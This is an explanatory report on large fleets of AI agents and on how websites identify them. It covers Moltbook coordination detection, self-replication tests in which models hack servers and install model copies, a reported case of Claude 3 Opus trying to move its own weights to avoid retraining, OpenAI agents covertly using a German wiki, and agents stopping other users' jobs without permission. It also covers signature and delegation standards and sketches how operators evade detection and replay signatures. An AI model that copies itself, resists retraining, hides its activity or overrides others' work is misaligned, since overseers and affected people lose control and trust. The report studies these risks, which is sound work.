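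They found 5,479 coordinated episodes on posts, which lasted four minutes and involved about nine agents on average. The count ranged from 2,058 to 7,485 depending on the number of agents and the time window used to define an episode. Excluding accounts known to do maintenance for the platform removed more than half of the coordinated posts in their main comparison, reducing the number from 5,479 to 2,375.

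Posts with an episode received about six times as much early engagement as similar posts without one. Part of that difference comes from the definition of an episode, which requires at least five agents to have engaged with the post.

Nobody has measured how often this method is wrong. Mukherjee and colleagues used Moltbook's spam flags as rough labels, with no independent human review, and they stressed that coordination isn't necessarily malicious. False alarms are likely on a site where thousands of agents wake on timers and read the same feed. The method is also likely to miss small groups, since the four accounts in Li's study could not have triggered a five-agent rule on their own. An operator who learns the rule can use four accounts at a time or leave longer pauses between them.

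Similar names can also suggest that accounts share an operator. Li stripped numbers and common endings such as "bot" from agents' names and found 1,448 groups of at least three agents with the same remaining name. These groups included 31% of all agents in the early sample. A group of 167 called "coalition_node" probably had one operator, but a group of 125 called "Gpt" could easily include strangers who picked the same obvious name. Names are the easiest thing for an operator to change, since a script can draw them from a list.

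### Tests that admit AI and exclude people

Some services would rather test a visitor directly than watch its behaviour for days. On a site for agents, the test has to work in the opposite direction from an ordinary CAPTCHA. Several programmers built such tests in which the visitor must compute a cryptographic function or list prime numbers very quickly. These keep out people working by hand, but a ten-line script with no AI can pass, as Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *aCAPTCHA*, pointed out. (This Li is not the one who studied Moltbook's timing.)

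Their own test tries to separate agents from both people and simple scripts. The visitor receives several hundred words on a subject such as biochemistry or cybersecurity, with the relevant facts scattered among some misleading conclusions. The visitor has 15 seconds to send back a short answer, which is too little time for a person to read the text. A script can't work out the answer without a language model. The test has three rounds, and a wrong or late answer in any of them ends the session.

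Xu and colleagues tried this on Claude Code, an agent made by Anthropic, in 20 sessions. They reported that 18 passed at the 15-second limit, with a median of 7.1 seconds per round. However, they counted a session as a pass if no round took too long, even if an answer was wrong. Eighteen complete sessions would have produced 54 rounds, but the experiment recorded only 47 because wrong answers ended some sessions early. If those 47 were all the rounds attempted, at most 13 of the 20 sessions finished the test, which means it rejected a capable agent at least 35% of the time, though 20 sessions are too few for a firm estimate. An agent with a slower model would also have more trouble with the time limit.

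Xu and colleagues simulated 500 human attempts at the test instead of testing people, and calculated from published reading and typing speeds that a person would need at least 148 seconds per round. The estimate is convincing for someone who reads the text unaided, but a person could have a chatbot or an agent answer and then write the posts themselves. Passing the test, like solving a puzzle on Moltbook, is therefore weak evidence of who controls the account.

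*Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) combines a similar challenge with other evidence. Its software generates a small simulated situation, computes the answer to a question about it, and sends the visitor only a written report and the question. The result goes into a single score, along with passive evidence and any verified declaration the agent makes about itself. The site uses this score to decide which operations to allow. The added evidence should make it harder to pass by answering one puzzle, but a high score still concerns a single visitor, so one agent could take the challenge for every account in a fleet. With a test like aCAPTCHA, the agent would read about 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per attempt, or about 20 million for 10,000 accounts.

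## How the risks compare with those of AI that copies itself

Before anyone used a script to register half a million agents, researchers were already studying AI systems that might copy themselves. They worried that such a system could spread to machines that nobody supervises, so that switching off the original would no longer stop it. Agents in a scripted fleet don't need this ability, because an ordinary program does the copying. The dangers are arguably still similar, because the harm that agents do depends more on how many there are, how fast they act, how long they last and how hard they are to shut down than on who started the copying. A script provides numbers and speed, and weak identity checks let the fleet last because its operator can replace every account that a site blocks.

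This argument includes four sources of harm but supports expecting only three of them in a scripted fleet. The fourth is that the fleet is hard to shut down, but neither a script nor a weak sign-up form makes it so once somebody reaches its operator.

### What tests of self-copying have found

In 2024 the evaluation organisation METR described "rogue replication", in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown, as a threat in its own right. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then split the ability to replicate into parts it could test. Its RepliBench tests, published in 2025, cover getting money and computing power, obtaining a model's weights, installing a copy on a new machine and keeping it running. Some tasks involve identity checks, such as passing a financial service's know-your-customer procedure.

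According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded at under 5% of a subset of 11 self-replication tasks, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worse at installing copies and keeping them running. The tasks were simplified and separate, and AISI cautioned that even a perfect score would not show that a model could copy itself in practice or would try to do so unprompted. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems still could not combine, over long periods and in real environments, the abilities needed for loss of control.

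Three months later, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reported tests of the whole sequence. The team at Palisade Research told an agent to break into a named server, steal a login, copy a model's weights and supporting software onto the server, and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs (81%), while Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in two of 36.

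These figures exclude runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused 46 times out of 82, so its success rate was 33% excluding refusals and 15% including them. Claude and GPT installed copies of Qwen, whose weights anyone can download, rather than copies of themselves, because their own weights stay on their companies' servers. Qwen models did copy themselves, with a best success rate of 33%. In one experiment, a Qwen model spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes after a single prompt from a person.

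A population of copies grows only if each copy produces, on average, more than one working copy before somebody shuts it down. At an 81% success rate, two targets per copy are enough. The larger Qwen model succeeded only 6% of the time at the third step of a chain, so each copy would need about 16 targets. Every target must also have graphics processors powerful enough to run the model, and Air and colleagues thought finding such servers was probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

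The test servers were also easy to break into, because each had one planted weakness and no defences. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes O'Reilly, the security researcher who also found the hole in Moltbook's database, comparing such environments to "soft jelly". He added that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would be very noticeable.

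These obstacles are shrinking. By September, OpenAI had announced a model with a "Critical" rating for cybersecurity, according to TechSpot. Anthropic has since tested models with under 30 billion parameters and found they can complete many of the steps, according to Mint's *AI Models May No Longer Need Data Centres To Self-Replicate*. Stronger models such as GLM-5.2 completed the whole sequence in simplified tests, particularly on poorly secured household devices such as Android TVs.

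In October, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) still rated the evidence for autonomous replication "Speculative" in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They based the rating on two studies with conflicting results and considered only systems available up to mid-2025. The rating is therefore out of date on what models can do, but their criticism that tests are unrealistic also applies to Palisade's tests.

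A model that can copy itself might do so without instructions, a risk that doesn't arise with a scripted fleet. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus, after training on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, tried to move its own weights elsewhere in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests by late 2025.

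### Are scripts faster?

Palisade built a simulator that extrapolates from its test results. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that in the simulation, with an unlimited supply of vulnerable machines, Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, which Palisade calls an upper limit. Nagli said that his agent had registered 500,000 accounts on Moltbook, a site with hardly any checks, so a script that registers accounts can easily be faster at first than an AI that copies itself.

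Self-copying can catch up because every copy can make more copies, while a script normally adds accounts at a steady rate. A replication in Palisade's tests took 30 to 60 minutes. If the number of copies doubled every hour, it would pass 500,000 in 19 hours, though the copies would probably run out of machines to break into long before then.

An account also requires much less than a running agent. Nagli's half a million accounts needed no model behind them, whereas each of Palisade's copies was a working model on its own hardware. The operator of a fleet of working agents has to pay for their model calls, but when an agent copies itself onto other people's machines, the owners of those machines pay for the electricity and hardware. Scripts therefore provide numbers and speed where the harm comes from accounts, as with fake reviews or votes, but the operator's budget limits a fleet that has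 to do real work.

### Do weak checks make a fleet last?

Suppose a site blocks each of a spammer's 10,000 accounts after five days on average. The spammer needs 2,000 new accounts a day to keep the fleet at the same size. If registration is free, a script can keep creating them. If each account requires a phone number that costs a dollar, maintaining the fleet costs $2,000 a day, or $10,000 a day if the site finds accounts in one day instead of five. Whether the spammer can keep the fleet running therefore depends on the price of an account and how quickly the site detects it, both of which the site can change.

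There is less evidence that operators actually replace blocked accounts in this way. Li described new high-volume commenters on Moltbook taking the place of four accounts that had written a third of all comments and then went quiet. One of the new commenters, ClaudeOpenBot, wrote 8,337 comments in about ten hours. But it did so on 5 February, the day the four accounts were busiest, and nothing connects it to their operator.

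Li also found that 474 of 629 accounts first classed as autonomous (75.4%) posted nothing in the later part of the study. Moltbook had cancelled every agent's key in between, so these agents may have stopped because nobody renewed their credentials. If so, they depended on a person even to sign in, unlike a self-sustaining AI.

The dates only partly support this explanation. Moltbook was back online with new keys on 3 February, but Li's first period ran until 5 February. An agent whose owner reconnected it could have posted for two more days, then stopped, and still been among the 474. Li is also inconsistent about the reset, writing in one place that all agents had to re-authenticate and in another that agents on a schedule resumed without manual reconfiguration. If those agents could resume by themselves, the reset can't explain why they stopped posting.

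Li suggests that many of the accounts were trials that their owners abandoned. Some owners may have stopped paying for model calls. Others may have registered again under another name, since 37,130 accounts posted for the first time in the later period. Some accounts may have been plain scripts on timers. Short stays were normal on Moltbook, and Li doesn't compare the 75.4% with the disappearance rate among irregular accounts.

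### What difference an operator makes

A fleet run by a person is easier to stop than an AI that sustains its own copies. The operator pays for servers and model calls, which leaves records, and can be asked or forced to stop. When the operator switches off the script that launches agents, the fleet stops growing, and when they stop paying, agents that need a commercial model stop working. An AI that sustains its own copies has no such operator, and someone trying to end it would have to find every copy.

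An operator is also a source of danger. An AI might copy itself without wanting to hurt anyone, but a fraudster who runs agents chooses victims and learns from failures. After a site bans the agents, the fraudster still has the script, the agents' files and any lessons about how the site caught them.

The distinction is less clear when a person deliberately releases an AI that copies itself. Air and colleagues call this an "AI worm", after the computer worms that have spread between machines for decades. The person supplies the harmful intent and may pay for only the first machine, which would cost one or two dollars an hour for the smaller Qwen models. After that, the person may be no more able to stop the copies than anyone else, so an arrest that would end a scripted fleet might not stop a worm.

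### Agents that copy their own files

An agent can copy itself without copying a model. As *Personality self-replicators* points out, the text files that make an OpenClaw agent distinctive total only about 50 kilobytes. In the essay's example, a user tells her agent to copy itself and goes to bed. The agent uses her hosting account to rent a server, installs OpenClaw there, uploads its files and starts the copy. Current models can do each of these steps.

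This is harmless while Alice is paying attention, but it becomes a problem if she forgets about the copy, or if the copy makes more copies and gets its own money through gig work, cryptocurrency or scams. The essay's author expects agents that spread well to become more common, as their files change from copy to copy and the successful versions survive. The author compares the likely damage to that of computer viruses, and considers a model copying its own weights much more serious, because a model that could do that in the real world might be capable enough to threaten human control.

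Such an agent is easier to make than Palisade's worm but depends on more companies. It needs a server host, a model provider and a way to pay them, and losing any of these could stop it. Switching to a downloadable model removes the need for a model provider, but the agent then needs much more powerful hardware.

An agent doesn't have to copy itself to keep running after its owner forgets about it. An agent on a free server with a saved login could continue for months, and a site that looked up its operator would find a real person who had no idea what it was doing. A credential that expires unless a person renews it handles this case better than a thorough identity check at registration.

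### Agents that recruit other people's agents

A spammer can also use agents that belong to others, as the Moltbook campaign with hidden instructions tried to do. *When Agents Talk* found 3,378 posts with explicitly malicious content, 1.5% of its sample, including posts that urged agents to install untrusted add-ons or run commands on their owners' computers. The paper doesn't measure how many agents did so.

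In principle, such instructions can spread by themselves. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration of a prompt that made AI applications pass it on to other AI applications, without copying any model. Identity checks are a poor defence against this because the recruited agents have honest owners and valid credentials. Limiting how many agents one person can register doesn't help either, since the spammer has registered only one.

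### Harm that no operator chose

In spring 2026, thousands of AI agents used DseWiki, an obscure German-language programming wiki, as a message board. They were trading answers to a timed test, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). TechSpot reported that the activity lasted about six weeks and that outside researchers, who discovered it in late August, reconstructed around 18,000 posts.

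Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the agents were OpenAI's and that the company did not disclose the incident. The agents therefore had a single operator, with a known address and the power to switch them off. This was little help to the wiki, because the posts didn't identify the operator. Investigators relied on clues such as traffic from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and repeated visits by OpenAI employees afterwards, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI Agents Break Out of Testing and Hijack German Wiki*.

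Limits on posting would not have helped much either, because the agents together averaged about 430 posts a day, or a handful each over the whole period.

Agents doing exactly the work they were given can also produce worse results together than alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine (one manager and eight programmers) running on the same model. In one task, they had to write a program that decides which of 100 hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the budget allowed for 14 treatments. Since 28 patients had sepsis, any program within the budget would miss at least half of them.

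Teams tended to sacrifice more patients than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but only one point for Sonnet 4.6. But stronger models didn't always do worse in teams. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points.

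Srinivasan and colleagues attributed much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, or fix it. In a statistical analysis, these three differences accounted for 84% of the gap. That figure may be too high, because the AI model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, though it had to support each label with a quotation. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help. Giving one agent authority over the safety of the whole program, along with a written safety specification, raised the share of cases caught by 32 percentage points compared with an ordinary team.

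*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving everyone with separate agents for each user, in 77 scenarios across four settings. In one setting, four to sixteen researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% if they could message one another and 7% if they couldn't.

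Agents in larger groups left more to others. Among GPT-5.6-sol agents, the share that did anything fell from 82% in groups of four to 25% in groups of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Communication did not always help. At a simulated clinic, Opus 5 agents that could message one another booked urgent patients successfully in 69.5% of cases, compared with 81% for those that could not.

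The shared service could prevent some of the damage. When agents placed a group order, Paliskara and colleagues blocked the checkout until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of previously failed runs then succeeded. Since 45% succeeded when rerun without the block, the block accounts for about 28 percentage points.

Both studies simulated small groups, so they don't show how a fleet of thousands would behave. But they show that many agents can cause harm without a malicious operator or an AI that escapes control. Knowing every operator's name would not have made the sepsis program safer or the computing budget fairer.

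### Which controls work against both

| Control | Fleet run by a person | AI that copies itself |
|---|---|---|
| Making new accounts costly or limiting them per person | Makes replacing blocked accounts harder | Has the same effect on sites where the AI needs accounts |
| Credentials that expire unless a person renews them | Stops forgotten agents, but a determined operator will renew | Ends access to a site, but the copies keep running |
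| Payment and identity checks for rented servers | Adds cost and can lead to the operator | Hinders copies that rent, but not those on hacked machines |
| Blocking by model providers | Works until the operator changes provider | Has no effect on copies that carry their own weights |
| Securing servers and watching for large file transfers | Does little, since the fleet needn't break into anything | Is a main defence against copies that spread by hacking |
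| Legal action against the operator | Can end the whole fleet | Can punish whoever released it, if anyone did, but may not stop it |

The controls that work against both human-run fleets and AI that copies itself apply to things any agent needs, such as accounts, servers and money. Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë* reports that researchers quoted by TechCrunch said an AI still finds it harder to sustain copies without human help because it has to pay for a server and sometimes prove its identity. One of them, Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought unauthorised copying might be easier inside an AI company, which already has the servers and software for running powerful models. An agent there would not have to open an account with anyone.

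Controls that rely on finding the operator work only if there is one. When investigators trace a scripted fleet's server to a customer, they may have found the person who can switch the fleet off. But if they trace a self-copying AI to a hacked server, the account holder is only a victim of the hack.

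## How an agent proves which service it comes from

A website can judge an agent by its past behaviour only if the site recognises the agent when it returns. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing Web Bot Auth, a way for agents to sign their requests so that sites can recognise them. The method usually identifies the service that runs an agent, such as OpenAI or Amazon, and not the person using it.

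### Why names, addresses and shared secrets fail

A web request gives the sender's name in a line called User-Agent, but anyone can copy that name. Amazon has complained that Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, presents itself as ordinary Chrome, according to Srinivasan (2026) in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web’s Rules of Engagement*. There can be an innocent reason for this. Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a working group draft from September 2026, that an agent driving a browser may need to give the browser's name so that pages display properly.

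IP addresses are harder to fake, and some companies publish lists of the ones their bots use. But many agents run on rented cloud servers, and cloud companies share addresses between customers and reassign them. Rijo (2026) wrote in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* that a list of approved addresses is out of date within a week. A company can buy its own block of addresses, but this is expensive, and the block may have a bad reputation from its previous owner.

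A shared secret, such as an API key, works between two parties who already know each other. An agent that might visit any site on the web would have to arrange a secret with each one beforehand. If it used the same secret everywhere, any of those sites could impersonate it at the others. Public-key signatures avoid this because the site needs only the public key.

### Signing and checking a request

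The draft works as follows:

1. The service that runs the agent creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one in a file on its website, called a key directory.
2. When the agent requests a page, it signs selected parts of the request with the private key.
3. The agent adds three headers, which are labelled lines at the top of a web request. They contain the signature, a list of what it covers, and the address of the public keys.
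4. The site fetches the key directory from that address, unless it has a recent copy, and uses the right key to check the signature.
5. If the signature is valid, the site can log, limit, allow or block requests by that address, much as it does now with IP addresses.

For example, a customer's assistant might look at boots in an online shoe shop. This request follows the example in the draft, with invented and shortened values:

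```
GET /boots HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="assistant.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1700000000; expires=1700011111;
    keyid="NFcW..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:gHzp...:
```

| Part of the request | Purpose |
|---|---|
| `Signature-Agent` | Gives the address of the public keys. A real request has a full HTTPS address here. |
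| `@authority` | Puts the shop's domain name under the signature. The agent can sign the full target address (`@target-uri`) instead. |
| `signature-agent` | Puts the address of the keys under the signature, so that nobody can swap it. |
| `created` and `expires` | Set the period of validity, in seconds since the start of 1970. Here it is just over three hours. The draft recommends at most 24. |
| `keyid` | Identifies the right key in the directory by a fingerprint computed from the key itself. |
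| `tag` | Marks the signature as meant for Web Bot Auth and not for some other use. |
| `Signature` | Contains the signature itself. |

The shop has to remember where it found each key. Suppose a spammer publishes a key at spam.example and the shop stores it by fingerprint alone. The spammer can then sign a request with that key but give assistant.example as the address. The shop already has a key with the right fingerprint, so it accepts the signature and attributes the request to assistant.example. The real service cannot notice, because the shop never fetches its directory. The draft therefore requires sites to look up the address and the key together.

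A service can change its keys without losing its reputation, because sites recognise it by its address. It publishes the new key alongside the old one, which it removes later. If someone steals a key, the service can only remove it from the directory, because the draft has no way to revoke keys. A site that has a copy of the directory will accept the stolen key until it refreshes that copy. In the draft's example, sites can keep a copy for a day, but *Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth* (Singh, 2026) recommends a few minutes for directories that serve many operators. If a directory is temporarily unreachable, sites keep their old copy so that an outage doesn't cancel a service's keys everywhere.

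### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a key from that address signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that the signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether the request is authorised. A spammer can register a domain, publish a key there and correctly sign ten thousand fake reviews. To show that a customer approved a purchase, the agent needs a separate delegation credential.

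A site's operator can infer nothing from a missing signature, because most requests are unsigned and an unsigned request may come from a person, an honest bot or a dishonest one.

The signature in the sample covers only the shop's domain name and the address of the keys. The agent can add the page and the type of request, such as reading a page or submitting a form. To cover the contents of a form, such as a shoe size or delivery address, the agent must add a digest, a short code computed from those contents. Meunier and Major made the digest optional because most automated requests only fetch pages, and a compulsory digest would force agents to hold everything in memory before sending it.

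### Copying a signed request

Someone who obtains a signed request can send it again, which is called a replay. Encryption hides requests from most outsiders, but not from an intermediary that handles the traffic or anyone with access to a site's detailed logs. The copy works only at the site for which the agent signed it, but a signature like the one in the sample is valid there for any page and any action until it expires. A script sending ten copies a second could make 864,000 valid requests with a 24-hour signature, or 600 with a one-minute signature.

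A site could prevent this by requiring a nonce, a value that the agent uses only once, and rejecting any request that repeats one. All of the site's servers would then need a shared, up-to-date record of used nonces. The draft lets each site decide whether to do this. Singh had not found any verifier that checked for repeated nonces. Rijo reported that Cloudflare doesn't check either and advises an expiry of about a minute.

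Some of Cloudflare's own engineers thought the method might not be secure enough. Patton (2025) raised this concern on an IETF mailing list and proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, so that a copied signature would fail on any other connection. The September draft instead keeps signatures independent of the connection so that they can pass through intermediaries.

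### One operator with many addresses

An operator can abandon one address and open another, and a spammer has every reason to do so once its address is blocked. Meunier and Major say the protocol does not try to prevent this. They designed it for honest agents that want sites to recognise them, and a service with a good record has a reason to keep its address.

The protocol also doesn't limit how many addresses an operator can have at once. Sites ignore anything after a question mark in the address, since otherwise an operator could create endless identities from one file. But each subdomain counts as a separate identity, and each file on a single server can too, so a script could set up 10,000 identities. A site can respond by treating everything under one domain name as a single visitor, and a spammer then has to buy more domain names to get more identities.

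Many operators can also share one address. Companies run agents on Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, which signs their browser traffic with the service's own key, though Rijo reported that Amazon plans separate keys for customers. With a single key, a site can't tell whether 10,000 agents belong to one customer or to 10,000 different customers, and if it blocks the address, it blocks all the customers who share it.

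Singh, who develops software for hosting key directories, suggested that a host give each operator a separate subdomain and never hold the operators' private keys. Sites could then block one operator without affecting the rest. This would limit fleets only if the host checked that one person hadn't signed up many times.

Signatures help against a spammer whose fleet of agents pretends to come from a well-known service, because the spammer doesn't have that service's private key. This works reliably only if the real service signs all of its requests.

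### How many agents sign

According to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, OpenAI signs requests from its ChatGPT agent, AgentCore signs by default, and Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai check signatures for the sites they serve. But Lumar describes the method as "still niche on the open web". Biometric Update reported that Cloudflare's directory of known bots and agents has more than 800 entries and receives about 50 applications a week. Those counts don't measure the share of agent traffic that is signed, and nobody seems to have published that figure.

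Google signs only some of the requests from its Google-Agent and advises sites to keep relying mainly on IP addresses and related checks, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests*. Until Google signs all of them, a site can't reject a request that claims to come from Google-Agent just because it is unsigned, so an impostor can leave out the signature. Loosemore (2026) warns in *Know Your Agent* that some agents work inside the customer's own browser or app, where a site may see only an ordinary signed-in customer.

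The standard is also late. The working group's charter, in the IETF's *WG Action* (2025), called for a specification to be submitted for approval in April 2026, but the group didn't adopt its first draft until 1 September. Not all existing systems follow that draft. In July, Singh found that at least one major verifier accepted only an older format of the Signature-Agent header, so an agent that followed the current rules could fail that verifier's check.

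### Cards that describe an agent

The operator of a site that recognises an address may still want to know what the agent is for and whom to contact about it. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a file for this information, called a Signature Agent Card. The card can include the agent's name, a contact address, its purpose and how many requests to expect, for example 10 a second on average and 100 at most. Anyone can publish a registry, which is a list of links to such cards.

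The service writes its own card, so a spammer can describe a fleet of fake reviewers as a research tool. A signature shows that nobody has altered the card, but not that its contents are true. The May 2026 version also has no field for how many agents the operator runs.

A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol that Google introduced in 2025, uses Agent Cards to describe agents to other agents. Before handing over part of a task, an agent can read another agent's card to find out what that agent can do, where to reach it and how to sign in. Web Bot Auth's charter excludes such connections between agents. Each provider writes the A2A cards for its own agents and can publish thousands of them.

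### Identities inside an organisation

A delivery firm with 10,000 agents has an easier problem, because it controls the machines they run on. It can use SPIFFE, a standard for giving every running program its own identity. The platform checks which program it is running and issues a certificate or token in that program's name, usually valid for only a short time.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, began a preview of separate identities for agents in late 2026, according to Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents*. Agents often share a role, which is a set of permissions. With separate identities, a company can give different rules to two agents in the same role and see in its logs what each one did.

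Programs with such certificates can use mutual TLS, in which the visitor presents a certificate as well as the website. On an ordinary secure connection, only the website presents one. Mutual TLS works well when one organisation, or a few partners, can agree on whose certificates to accept, but websites in general have no such agreement about agents. In addition, the secure connection often ends at an intermediary such as Cloudflare, so the site behind it doesn't see the visitor's certificate directly.

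| Identity | Who vouches for it | Where it is useful | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth signature | Whoever controls the address | Websites open to the public | Who the operator is and how many addresses they have |
| Signature Agent Card or A2A Agent Card | The agent's own service | Websites (Signature Agent Card) or other agents (A2A) | Whether the description is true |
| SPIFFE identity, including when used with mutual TLS | The organisation running the agent | Inside that organisation and with partners | Whether an outsider should trust the organisation |

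An organisation can give every agent in its fleet one of these internal identities, whereas Web Bot Auth does not identify individual agents. But because the organisation issues the identities itself, a spammer who runs the whole system can create 10,000 valid ones and show a website whichever are convenient.

### The dispute over gatekeepers

Because new addresses are cheap, a site has little reason to trust one it has never seen. It will probably favour addresses with a long record or a large company behind them. The main objection to Web Bot Auth is therefore that it could make access to the web depend on the approval of a few companies.

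Several engineers raised the objection at a working group meeting in Montreal in November 2025, according to minutes from the IETF (2025). Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a bot that the consumer organisation Consumer Reports uses to check what prices an anonymous shopper would see. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can show it different prices. Gillmor also thought that if sites and evasive bots kept up their contest, the overall effect would be a "fast lane for well-resourced providers". Alissa Cooper questioned whether identity was a good substitute for behaviour, which is what sites care about. So many people disagreed with the charter that one of the chairs, David Schinazi, said the group had perhaps started too soon.

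Supporters can reply that small operators are already at a disadvantage. Singh pointed out that sites keep lists of a few dozen large services and turn away the agents of individuals and small firms however well they behave. With a signature, a small operator can at least build a record without owning a block of IP addresses. This is a good argument for operators who are happy to be recognised, but a signature doesn't help the price checker, whose work depends on going unrecognised.

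Cloudflare's position adds to the concern, since it helped write the standard and also checks signatures for many sites. As Rijo noted, Cloudflare added signatures to its verified bots programme on 1 July 2025, the same day it began testing a system that charges crawlers for access. A site can't bill a crawler without knowing whose it is, so Cloudflare has a commercial reason to want bots to identify themselves, though this doesn't make the standard a bad one.

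Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, proposed an alternative in which the site doesn't learn which bot is visiting. An operator first registers with an organisation called an anchor, which might check that the operator is a real company or charge a fee. The bot then shows a site that it has the anchor's approval by using a zero-knowledge proof, a way to prove a statement without revealing anything else. The site, or a service working for it, issues the bot an anonymous credential for a limited number of requests. The site or service can also detect a bot that tries to get a second credential with the same approval in the same period.

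A housing site could then slow down a bot that makes too many requests, but couldn't use the credential to single out one that monitors it for discrimination. The site also could no longer block a particular bot or audit what it did. Rescorla and Barnes warned that their proposal had not yet received much security analysis. The working group scheduled 40 minutes for each of the two approaches in July 2026 (IETF, 2026), then adopted the signature draft in September.

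The anonymous approach would limit fleets only as well as the anchors do. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledged that a bot could get several credentials if registration were cheap. If an anchor charged $100, as in one of their examples, a spammer who wanted 10,000 separate allowances would have to pay $1 million, but a hobbyist who wanted only one would still have to pay $100. Anchors could also become gatekeepers themselves. Rescorla and Barnes want bots to need only a few credentials, which is easiest if there are few anchors, but an operator that all of them turned down would have no credential to show.

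## How an agent proves whom it acts for and what it may do

A signature from assistant.example shows a shoe shop which service sent a request, but not whether any customer asked for shoes. Before the shop charges a card and ships the shoes, it needs to know which customer the agent is acting for and whether she allowed it to spend that much.

### Borrowed logins

Many people let an agent act for them by giving it their own password, according to *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Security engineers call this impersonation. If an agent buys boots this way and the customer later denies buying them, the shop can't settle the matter from its records. An agent that runs on its owner's computer under her user account has much the same effect, since it can do whatever she can.

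A password also doesn't limit what an agent can do. An agent given one to buy boots can also change the delivery address or read five years of orders. The customer can tell the agent to spend at most $150, but the shop never sees that instruction, so the limit holds only if the agent obeys it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection to pasting a credit card number into a chat and asking the agent to book a flight within a budget.

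With delegation, the agent has its own credential, and the shop can identify both the agent and the customer who gave it permission. The shop can accept the agent's order but refuse its request to change the address, and it can cut off the agent without locking out the customer.

A delegation credential only works if the agent presents it. Agents that operate a browser bypass the controls that services build into their APIs, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used sign-in standards. For example, an agent that uses the ordinary checkout while signed in as the customer never presents a delegation credential. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also easy.

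### An on-behalf-of token, field by field

Most proposals build on OAuth, the usual standard for access tokens. Suppose the shop supports delegation and a customer wants her assistant to buy boots for up to $150:

1. The assistant sends her to the shop's authorization server, which handles sign-in and permissions.
2. She signs in there herself, so the assistant never sees her password. The server shows her which agent is asking and what it wants to do.
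3. She approves, and the agent proves its own identity to the server.
4. The server issues a signed token that identifies both of them.
5. The agent sends the token with its order, and the shop checks the order against it.

The contents of the token might look like this, with invented values:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "aud": "https://orders.shop.example",
  "sub": "customer-58213",
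  "act": { "sub": "https://assistant.example/agents/7" },
  "scope": "orders:create",
  "authorization_details": [
    { "type": "purchase", "max_total": "150.00", "currency": "USD" }
  ],
  "iat": 1700000000,
  "exp": 1700000900,
  "jti": "b41f..."
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | The server that made and signed the token. The shop must already trust it and have its public key. |
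| `aud` (audience) | The service that should accept the token. Any other service should reject it. |
| `sub` (subject) | The customer whose authority the agent is using. |
| `act` (actor) | The agent. |
| `scope` | The kind of action allowed. This agent can create orders but can't read old ones. |
| `authorization_details` | Finer limits, here a maximum of $150. |
| `iat` and `exp` | The times of issue and expiry, here 15 minutes apart. |
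| `jti` | A unique number for this token, which helps the server to cancel it. |

The `act` field comes from Token Exchange, a 2020 extension of OAuth. The field for finer limits comes from another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, which NIST describes as a response to the coarse permissions in older tokens.

If the agent orders boots for $180, or sends the order after 16 minutes, the shop refuses the order. The agent can't raise the limit, because that would invalidate the server's signature. But nothing in the token prevents the agent from placing a second or tenth order for $150, so the shop has to keep track of what the agent has spent under that token.

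The usefulness of the `act` field also depends on what the server puts there. If the server uses the same value for every assistant from one service, the shop can tell the customers apart but not their assistants.

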